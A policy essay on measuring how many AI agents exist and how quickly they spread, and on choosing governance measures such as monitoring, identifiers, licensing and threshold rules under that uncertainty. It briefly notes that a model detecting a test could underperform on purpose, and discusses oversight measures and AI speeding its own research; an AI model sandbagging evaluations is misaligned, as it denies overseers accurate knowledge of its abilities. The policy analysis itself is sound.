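Suppose a developer sells one booking agent to 1,000 travel companies. Each company handles 1,000 trips a day and starts a new instance for every trip. An instance runs for four minutes and starts two sub-agents.

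| What someone counts | Number of "agents" |
|---|---|
| Products | 1 |
| Business customers | 1,000 |
| Instances running at an average moment | About 2,800 |
| Instances started in a day | 1,000,000 |
| Instances and sub-agents started in a day | 3,000,000 |

If the developer made the agent twice as fast, the number running at once would fall to about 1,400, even though customers would buy just as many tickets.

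*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 products, down from 67 systems in the first edition. The number fell because the researchers tightened their criteria, so the drop is not evidence of how many agents exist. The index is more useful for describing the market. Of the 30 products, 24 were new or had gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025, and nearly all ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

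Measuring running time avoids some of these problems. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers each used an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per day, and that more than two thirds averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. But a slow agent adds more hours than a fast one doing the same task, and running time doesn't measure the quality of the work.

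### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

The best-known count of agents was badly misleading. OpenClaw is free software that runs an agent on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in late 2025, and it became popular within days in January 2026. People could use it without any company's approval, and no company could count them.

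Matt Schlicht, who runs the company Octane AI, then launched Moltbook, a discussion site meant for these agents. A user could suggest that an agent visit Moltbook, and the agent could open an account and post. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* reports that the site grew from just over 30,000 agents on a Friday to more than 1.5 million by the following Monday.

Researchers at the security company Wiz got into the site's database and found that about 17,000 people owned its agents. That is 88 agents per person, Wiz's Gal Nagli told Calcalist, and anyone could create millions more with a simple loop. Nagli had registered about 500,000 of the accounts himself, according to The Daily Wire. Without those, there would be about 59 agents per person.

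Even the remaining million may include many accounts with no AI behind them. Fortune (2026) reported that Moltbook did not check whether a program or a person was posting, and that Nagli could edit any post on the site. The database also exposed the keys that controlled the agents' accounts.

The episode is still evidence that agents are spreading quickly. Within weeks, thousands of people gave an experimental agent access to their computers without waiting for an employer or a regulator. But the headline figure was nearly 90 times the number of people involved, and a public register that counted agents instead of owners could mislead in the same way.

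### Businesses, workers and consumers

Surveys of businesses have better samples, but most ask about AI in general. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. These figures don't separate the use of agents from other uses of AI, such as asking a chatbot to shorten an email.

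In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of an agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting. No more than 10% reported expanding use in any single department, such as marketing or IT. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

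Consumers have taken up agents quickly since the big technology companies began offering them. Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). That is between 2% and 3% of the two countries' combined population, but the figure doesn't show how many of those people went on to use Muse.

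### Agents on the web

Bot traffic figures include more than agents, though some headlines suggest that agents already dominate the web. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reported Cloudflare's finding that automated systems made 57.5% of requests to web pages. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, attributed the surge to agents, but the figure includes every kind of automated visitor, such as search engines' crawlers. Benjamin's *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (2026) uses data from the company 51Degrees, and many of the bots it counts collect text for AI companies and never try to buy anything.

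In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) gets a much smaller number by counting only assistants that operate a real browser on a person's behalf, such as Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Over 30 days, these made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors, and about 1 in 300 of those left after Packer removed ordinary bots.

Packer's sample comes from a few dozen customers of a new detection service, most of whom probably signed up because they had trouble with bots. The service can't detect agents that fetch pages without a browser, and it may miss some that behave like human users. But Packer sells agent detection and would benefit from a higher figure, so the low figure is more believable.

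Agent traffic has grown fast from this small base. Packer cites a study by Microsoft Clarity, a web analytics service, in which agent sessions rose 88% in three weeks. If that rate continued, agent sessions would equal all of today's traffic in about 30 weeks, so growth will almost certainly slow. The same study found 5.2 million agent sessions across 230,511 sites and apps, an average of only 23 each.

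Agents' visits may matter more than their number suggests. A quarter of the sessions in the Clarity study reached a checkout page and a fifth submitted a form. AI requests to login pages also rose eightfold in six months, according to data from the security company DataDome reported in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026). DataDome sells protection against such visitors, so its figures deserve more caution than Packer's.

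### The length of task an agent can finish

METR measures agents' abilities with a "time horizon". As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, while METR records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. If a task takes a person time h, then t/h = 1 and the agent has a 50% chance of success.

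The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can safely run alone. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours to finish a task that would take a person two hours. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, because they come with full instructions and a computer can check the result.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. Those rates imply annual growth of about 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working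 week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set, and METR estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

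Agents do much worse on work that a computer can't grade. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI's record of the work its researchers hand to agents gives a more realistic picture of task length.

| Time a person would need | Agents succeeded unaided, March 2026 | October 2026 |
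|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, compared with a week on METR's tasks. Progress was still rapid, though The Rundown AI notes that researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate.

The gap is wider if an agent has to be dependable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons from internal OpenAI and Google data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, both at an 80% success rate. Faisal gives Naam's real-work horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

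The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam had to infer the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on other tests, and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But a gap this large probably wouldn't disappear with better data, and a deployer deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised should give more weight to the horizon of minutes on delegated tasks than to the week-long benchmark horizon.

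### Who controls the models

The usual measure of dispersal is how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model three months behind would have a horizon a little over half as long as the leader's.

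The lag indicates when an ability becomes available to anyone with suitable hardware, but there is no good count of how many people use it. Download figures include automated and repeated downloads, and a downloaded model may never be run. Users can also have only partial control over an agent. OpenClaw users control the agent's software and memory, but many connect it to a vendor's model, and the vendor can cut them off.

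### Earlier forecasts

In September 2024, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, set a goal of a billion agents by the end of its 2026 fiscal year, which closed on 31 January 2026. In December 2025, Salesforce reported about 18,500 deals for its agent product, roughly 9,500 of them paid. Reaching a billion would have taken about 54,000 agents per deal. Salesforce fell far short if Benioff meant agents that customers had set up, but it may have reached the goal if every customer conversation counts as a new agent.

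Later forecasts have the same defect. Microsoft has repeatedly cited an estimate by the research company IDC that there will be 1.3 billion agents by 2028. In June 2025 Gartner, another research company, predicted that a third of business software would include agents by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. Gartner's prediction is easier to check, though it would count software whose agents hardly anyone uses.

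Forecasters have underestimated agents' abilities more often than they have overestimated them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, then called the forecast much too conservative. November's figure of about a working week suggests she was right, although it comes from a different set of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November.

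Forecasters may have erred in opposite directions because people selling agents made many of the predictions about numbers. Better models also don't automatically bring customers.

### What could slow agents down

Reliability is probably the biggest obstacle. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To complete it 90% of the time, the agent would need about 99.5% accuracy per step. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Performance also varies by task. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex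 coding tasks on the software that runs its models.

Companies that have read about Moltbook's exposed keys may hesitate to give theirs to an agent. Even when an agent works, it takes time to connect it to the company's records, decide what it may do and change the jobs around it. Websites such as Amazon may also block it. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

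Heavy use also requires a lot of computing. The Rundown AI puts the median OpenAI researcher's agent use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. If a million office workers used agents as heavily for 250 days a year, the annual bill would be $600 billion. Chips and power stations take years to build, so supply could limit use even if customers would pay.

### What could speed them up

Prices are falling fast enough to change that calculation. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the researcher's $2,400 of work would cost about $185 a year later. However, people tend to give cheaper models more to do, and the cost of benchmark questions may not be a good guide to the cost of long tasks.

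AI could also speed up its own development. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the difference.

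This is important evidence from an outside organisation with unusual access, but readers can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative. METR also had no comparison group, so more computing power or better ideas from people could explain some of the improvement.

### Two views of the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, much as electricity did. They treat improving models, building useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them as separate processes. Adoption moves as fast as institutions change. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that 40% of American adults had used generative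 AI by August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. Its argument depends on AI companies using their own agents for research, which they can do without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. If agents help improve the next generation of models, agents built on those models will do better research, and progress will accelerate. The group's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, described this happening by 2027. Later that year, the group pushed its forecasts back by several years.

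In November 2026 it reversed course, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* says all its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Until then, even the earliest individual forecast gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The update also puts the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the METR assessment similarly and saw no clear bottleneck ahead.

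Naam's data are the best reply to the fast view. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times those at OpenAI and Google. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Supporters of the fast view can answer that OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and that agents may speed up research greatly while people still supply the judgement.

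The two groups disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. In a joint article in November 2025, they agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system that could do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. They differ mainly on how likely that is.

So far, the evidence on businesses and web traffic fits the slow view, while the evidence from inside AI companies fits the fast view better. Both patterns could continue for some time. During 2027, for example, agents could take over most of the research at a few companies while still making up under 5% of visitors to an airline's website.

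## Choosing measures when the pace is uncertain

A government that decides today to require identifiers on agents can't know whether agents will be a small share of visitors to an airline's website or most of them by the time the rule takes effect. Waiting for forecasters to agree also carries risks, which can be serious. The government can favour measures that work well if agents spread quickly and cost little if they don't, so it doesn't have to predict the pace correctly.

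### Five properties

Chan and colleagues (2025) separated measures that need wide adoption, such as agent IDs, from those that help even their first user, such as rollback. They also thought developers could postpone tools for abilities that agents don't yet have, but they didn't say which measures should come first. How well a measure works if agents develop faster or slower depends on how widely it must be adopted, whether agents already have the abilities it addresses, its lead time, how its cost grows and how easily someone can reverse it.

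Lead time is the time between deciding on a measure and having it work in practice. A deployer can add a spending cap within weeks, while the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI will have taken 80 months from proposal to planned start. Part of any lead time goes to finding people who understand the subject. *AI Agent Governance*, a 2025 guide from the think tank IAPS, reported that only a few researchers were working on measures for agents.

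The cost of a measure matters most when it depends on people. An automated monitor that costs 5% as much as the agent it watches will still cost 5% as much when there are 16 times as many agents, but a company with five human reviewers would then need 80.

Reversibility is easy to overlook until something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell one another where to send internet traffic. Any network can claim to have a route to any other. In 2008 an internet provider trying to block YouTube in Pakistan accidentally sent out false routes and took the site down worldwide. A version of the protocol that lets networks verify these claims has spread slowly, because a network gains little by switching until many others have switched too. A flawed standard for agent identifiers could be just as hard to replace.

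Commitment devices are the clearest case of a measure that depends on abilities agents currently lack. They enforce promises between agents, for example by holding a payment until both sides deliver, and are most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complicated agreements.

The ratings below are rough judgements, and a different design could change some of them.

| Measure | Lead time | Who must adopt it before it works | Does the cost grow with the number of agents? | Easy to reverse? | Needs abilities agents lack? |
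|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending caps and stop buttons | Weeks to months | One deployer or bank | Little | Yes | No |
| Human approval of actions | Weeks | One deployer | Steeply | Yes | No |
| Automated monitoring | Months | One deployer | In proportion | Yes | No |
| Rollback | Months, where refunds or backups exist | One service | With the number of mistakes | Yes | No |
| Activity logs | Months | One deployer; every company in the chain, to follow a handoff | Storage a little, reading a lot | Yes, but leaked records stay leaked | No |
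| Signed identifiers and delegation tokens | Years | Most agent operators and services | Little | Hard once services rely on them | No |
| Public register | One to several years | Nearly all operators, before a missing code means anything | Little for companies, a lot for instances | Partly | No |
| Tracing with canaries | A year or more | Most model vendors | With the number of sessions searched | Yes | No |
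| Incident reporting | Months if voluntary, years if compulsory | A few large developers, to begin with | With the number of incidents | Yes | No |
| Conditions set by gatekeepers | Months | One large gatekeeper | Little | Yes, if the gatekeeper agrees | No |
| Clearer liability | Years | Nobody; it binds everyone a court can reach | With the number of disputes | Slowly | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Years | Insurers and all deployers | In proportion | Slowly | No, but insurers need claims data |
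| Licensing before deployment | Years | Nearly all developers | With the number of products | Hard | No |
| Agents that refuse illegal orders | Unknown | Each developer | Little | Yes | Yes, reliable refusal |
| Commitment devices | Unknown | Both sides of a deal | Little | Depends on the promise | Partly |

A single company can adopt most of the quick measures and later drop them. A government has less reason to speed up their adoption, though companies may neglect them where they conflict with profit. Chan and colleagues suspect, for example, that an AI company might hesitate to give users controls that limit advertising or purchases.

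Human approval is quick to introduce, reversible and useful to the first company that adopts it, but as the number of agents grows, it becomes less effective faster than any other measure in the table. A company that relies on it should already be working on a replacement.

### What a delay costs

If the number of agents doubles every *d* months and a measure takes *L* months to deliver, the number at delivery is:

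number today × 2^(L/d)

| Agents double every | Agents at delivery, starting now (24 months) | Agents at delivery, starting in a year (36 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2 times today's | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times |

The one-year delay makes little difference in the first row, but in the last row it means that four times as many agents are in use by the time the measure is in place.

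How much that matters depends on what has multiplied. If 16 times as many copies of one developer's product are running, the developer can add a signature to all of them with one update, but if there are 16 times as many separate operators, someone has to persuade each of them. Websites, contracts and users' habits are also slower to change than software. Delay therefore causes the most difficulty for identifiers, delegation and other measures that many parties have to adopt.

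Nothing keeps doubling at a constant rate for long, so the table is more useful for comparing starting dates than for predicting the number of agents in 2028.

### An invented example

Suppose a government doesn't know whether agents will spread fast or slowly, and can act now or wait two years. If it acts now, it can adopt a voluntary standard for identifiers, which it can later revise or withdraw, or pass a rigid licensing law, which prevents more harm but keeps many useful agents off the market. If it waits, it adopts the standard later. This costs less, but if agents spread fast, most services will have already settled on something else. All the numbers in this example are invented, and they could stand for billions of pounds.

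| Choice | Fast spread: benefit − cost | Slow spread: benefit − cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible standard now | 60 − 10 = 50 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Rigid licensing now | 70 − 50 = 20 | 20 − 50 = −30 |
| Wait, then adopt the standard | 15 − 6 = 9 | 12 − 6 = 6 |

Let *p* be the probability of fast spread. Starting the standard now is better than waiting if:

50p + 2(1 − p) > 9p + 6(1 − p)

This simplifies to 45*p* > 4, so acting now is better if *p* exceeds about 9%. For licensing, the same calculation gives 47*p* > 36, so *p* must exceed about 77%. A government that put the chance of fast spread at 30% should therefore start the standard but not the licensing law.

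The difference comes from what each choice risks and gains compared with waiting. If G is the gain when spread is fast and L is the loss when it is slow, the break-even probability is:

p = L / (L + G)

Starting the standard too early loses 4, while starting it in time gains 41. Licensing loses 36 if it starts too early and gains only 11 if it starts in time. Much of that loss arises because the law is hard to repeal quickly. If the government could repeal it fast enough to keep the net result under slow spread at −5, licensing would lose 11 when too early and gain 11 when in time, and its break-even point would fall to 50%.

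The case for the standard also depends on its being reversible. If it turned out to have a flaw like the Border Gateway Protocol's, and its value under fast spread fell from 50 to 15 because nobody could replace it, the break-even point would rise from 9% to 40%.

With these numbers, the standard beats licensing at either speed. Supporters of licensing would say that the example leaves out the harm they worry about most. If fast spread also caused a disaster, adding 200 in harm that only licensing could prevent, licensing would beat the standard once fast spread was more than about 16% likely. People who agree about the pace may therefore still disagree about licensing because they differ on how bad the worst case would be.

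### The Collingridge dilemma and option value

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a timing problem that regulators face with any new technology. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time the need is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that change has become slow and expensive. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds that laws change more slowly than technology, which scholars call the pacing problem. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the version of this timing problem that AI policymakers face.

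Governments have sometimes acted too early. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law from the 1980s. Read literally, it made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by jail. Forty years later, Amazon used it against Perplexity, and judges were still working out how it applied to a shopping agent.

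Acting late also has drawbacks. People already give agents their passwords, and each service that adapts to this makes a safer method harder to introduce.

Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that people can correct easily when they learn more. Economists would say that such decisions have option value, the value of being able to choose later with better information.

Suppose fast and slow spread are equally likely. In the invented example, licensing now is worth (20 − 30) / 2 = −5 on average. The government could instead keep the choice open by spending 1 on drafting the law and training inspectors, then bringing the law in a year later only if spread turns out to be fast. Even if the late start reduces the law's value in the fast case from 20 to 12, this plan is worth 12 / 2 − 1 = 5 on average, which is 10 more than licensing now.

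*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models the same problem for a company deciding whether to adopt AI. Faster progress makes AI more valuable but also gives the company more reason to put off steps it can't undo, since something better will soon be available. Under some conditions the best policy is a pilot, which lets the company learn without committing to one system.

Winter and Bullock apply this reasoning to governments, which they say should avoid rigid rules for now and spend heavily on staff, model testing, reporting requirements and whistleblower protection. Hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will be too late. They argue that these measures would hardly burden companies. An abandoned American reporting rule, for example, would have required about five companies to send an email every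 few months.

That argument is convincing when a rule covers only a few large developers. A reporting rule for every business that deploys an agent would cost much more, and extra funding doesn't always increase capacity quickly, as the EU AI Office has found when trying to hire.

Option value can also favour stricter regulation. A government can repeal a restriction, but nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. Winter and Bullock reply that regulation is harder to undo than it looks. That seems a good reason to hold back a rigid rule for shopping agents. But releasing a downloadable model that could break into hospital computer systems is irreversible, so the same reasoning supports delaying the release.

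### Arguments for acting early and for waiting

In *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* (September 2025), Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, recommends gathering evidence before writing detailed rules. It argues that nobody yet knows enough about how people will use agents, and sets out 12 main research questions and 45 narrower ones. It favours testbeds and sandboxes, in which companies try new systems under a regulator's supervision. A regulator could let agents make 10,000 real bookings and count how many tickets were for the wrong day. CSET also lists better measurement among the valuable first steps.

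Governments can begin cheaply by collecting public reports of harm. Stein and colleagues suggest that officials start there, then consider an ombudsman or compulsory reporting once they know what the reports miss.

Partnership on AI thought that unreliable agents and slow adoption gave governments time to prepare. That was reasonable in 2025, but a year later Meta's Muse gained 10 million accounts in six weeks. A sandbox with a few dozen companies can't reproduce what happens when millions of agents interact. People can also keep asking for more evidence indefinitely. Transformer, an AI news site, argued in November 2024 that people who want evidence first should say what evidence would persuade them to act.

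Others want to build infrastructure before practices become established. Shamir (2024), in *AI Agents*, argues that governments need ways to trace agents before settling who is liable, and proposes agent IDs that could also show which agent created which sub-agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's September 2026 memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, calls for standard IDs, model registries, testing, monitoring, incident reporting and incentives such as insurance.

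The case for starting early is strongest for these measures, because they have long lead times and need many adopters. But networks adopted the Border Gateway Protocol, another piece of infrastructure, before anyone had made it secure, so early standards should be voluntary and easy to replace. The United States has begun with a voluntary standards initiative for agents at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026), a summary of a February panel.

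A different approach is to invest in resilience, which means making likely victims harder to hurt and quicker to recover. In 2024, Chan and colleagues warned that even people with a complete picture of what agents are doing may lack the power to reduce the harm. A hotel that keeps a backup of its reservations where no agent can reach it can restore them without knowing whose agent deleted the originals. The backup also protects against human hackers and careless employees, so it is worth having even if agents never become common.

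However, resilience measures leave potential victims paying for precautions against other people's software, and small businesses can least afford them. Developers also have less reason to be careful if everyone else has prepared for their mistakes. Some harms aren't addressed by measures such as backups, which don't stop a booking agent from quietly favouring certain airlines.

Some people would restrict deployment early, by banning certain systems or requiring a licence like the approval a new medicine needs. Their best argument is that if an agent could help cause a catastrophe, a regulator that waits for the first case would act too late. Winter and Bullock object that governments have a poor record of predicting technology, that research would continue in other countries, and that AI might prevent disasters as well as cause them.

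The objection about other countries is a serious problem for a national ban on research, but less so for a licence to operate agents inside a country, because a government can enforce the licence on foreign companies that want customers there. A narrow licence, such as one for agents that control power stations, would also cost much less than one covering every shopping assistant.

Much of this disagreement fades when people discuss particular measures. People who want more evidence and people who want strict licensing can both support incident reporting, because it supplies evidence that licensing decisions also need. The disagreement is hardest to settle when neither acting nor waiting can be undone, as with the release of powerful open-weight models.

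### Rules that tighten at a threshold

A legislature can also pass a rule now that takes effect only when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a version for AI models, in which a developer promises specific safeguards if a model gains a specific ability. For agents, a law could require automated monitoring once a company's agents make more than a million payments a month.

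*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a study of how to pace AI development, observes that each rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. If a rule starts in 24 months, there could by then be 2, 4 or 16 times as many agents as today. A threshold rule that starts when there are four times as many agents could take effect in 12, 24 or 48 months.

Lead time makes it harder to tie a measure to a threshold number of agents. Suppose a monitoring system takes 24 months to build and has to work before there are 16 times as many agents as today. If the number of agents doubles every two years, work can wait until there are eight times as many. If it doubles every six months, work has to start now. The government can avoid most of this problem by having the system built in advance, so that only the legal duty depends on reaching the threshold.

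Choosing what to measure is difficult. The same booking service can count as one agent or three million, so companies could avoid a threshold based on the number of agents by changing how they count. A threshold based on money can go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They would let an agency update such definitions, and accept that this gives unelected officials more power.

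*Architecture Without an Architect?* discusses the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's preference for regulating what AI can do over banning particular techniques. Thresholds based on ability match the danger better, but abilities are difficult to observe. METR's time horizons, for example, are uncertain enough that a rule tied to them could take effect more than four months early or late. A model that detects a test could also perform below its actual ability.

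Anthropic adopted a threshold system for itself, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of ability and the safeguards each one required. The company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the 2026 version dropped this commitment and turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, though Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguards it already had. The company argued that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its policy.

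The thresholds were also hard to apply. According to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, Anthropic was in a "zone of ambiguity", where predefined levels of ability did not provide the clear signals it had hoped for. A law could solve the problem of competitors by binding all of them, but someone would still have to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and its developer would probably argue that it hadn't.

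O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose a threshold based on the cost of obeying the rule. The two authors usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. They suggest that some rules take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work, such as running tests and filing reports. Their sample wording, for a rule about dangerous models, would start the rule one month after an official finds that an automated test exists that:

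- wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones
- costs at most $10,000 per model
- is available to every company the rule covers
- produces a summary that people can check

Delaying a rule until a tool makes compliance cheap would protect small companies from high costs and give developers a reason to build the tool. This approach would suit a duty to log handoffs between agents, which is mostly paperwork that software could do. But O'Keefe and Frazier accept that a dangerous ability might arrive before the tool, in which case the rule would come too late. An official who disliked the rule could also delay it by repeatedly finding that no tool was good enough. Setting a latest start date for the rule would limit both problems.

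### How the recommendations fare on three paths

If agents spread slowly, doubling every two years or so, gathering evidence works well because sandbox results can arrive before most agents are in use. Standards groups have time to merge competing proposals for identifiers, and people can still review the riskiest actions. Partnership on AI recommends matching oversight to the stakes and to how reversible a task is, which is practical while the number of reviews stays manageable. Early licensing does the most damage at this pace. Winter and Bullock concede that if AI progress stalls, most of the capacity they want governments to build would be redundant, but the loss would be mainly public money.

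If agents spread fast through a few companies, a rule for the main model vendors would reach most agents, since nearly all the leading products already run on three companies' models. Incident reporting, canaries and automated monitoring would work fairly well. A regulator could also tell more easily whether a threshold had been reached, because it could get the figures from a few firms. Human approval would fail early, and a sandbox's report might come out after people had stopped using the products it covered.

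The main danger on this path is that one company's private system becomes the standard. Chan and colleagues compare this to online reviews, where a restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google. An operator would find it hard to leave a company's platform if its agent's record of good behaviour couldn't be moved either. A government that wants identifiers to work across companies should therefore say so before one system becomes the standard, since saying so takes much less time than designing its own system.

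The third possibility is that agents spread quickly through open weights and many people run them on their own computers. Usage data would then be scattered among many small operators, as Stein and colleagues warn, so a threshold based on vendors' figures might never be crossed.

A dangerous ability would appear in closed models first, but this would not give enough warning. With open-weight models about three months behind, a measure that takes 24 months to put in place, begun when a closed model gained the ability, would arrive about 21 months after an open-weight model had it. Licensing would have to prevent any release of the weights, but the strongest open-weight models come from China, where an American or European licence has little effect.

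Resilience measures work best on this path, because banks' payment checks and hotels' backups work wherever the agent runs. Identifiers would still help honest users get into websites. Chan and colleagues suggest that reports from the people and agents that deal with locally run agents could partly replace the vendors' missing records. They leave open who should respond to those reports, and a government could decide that now at almost no cost.
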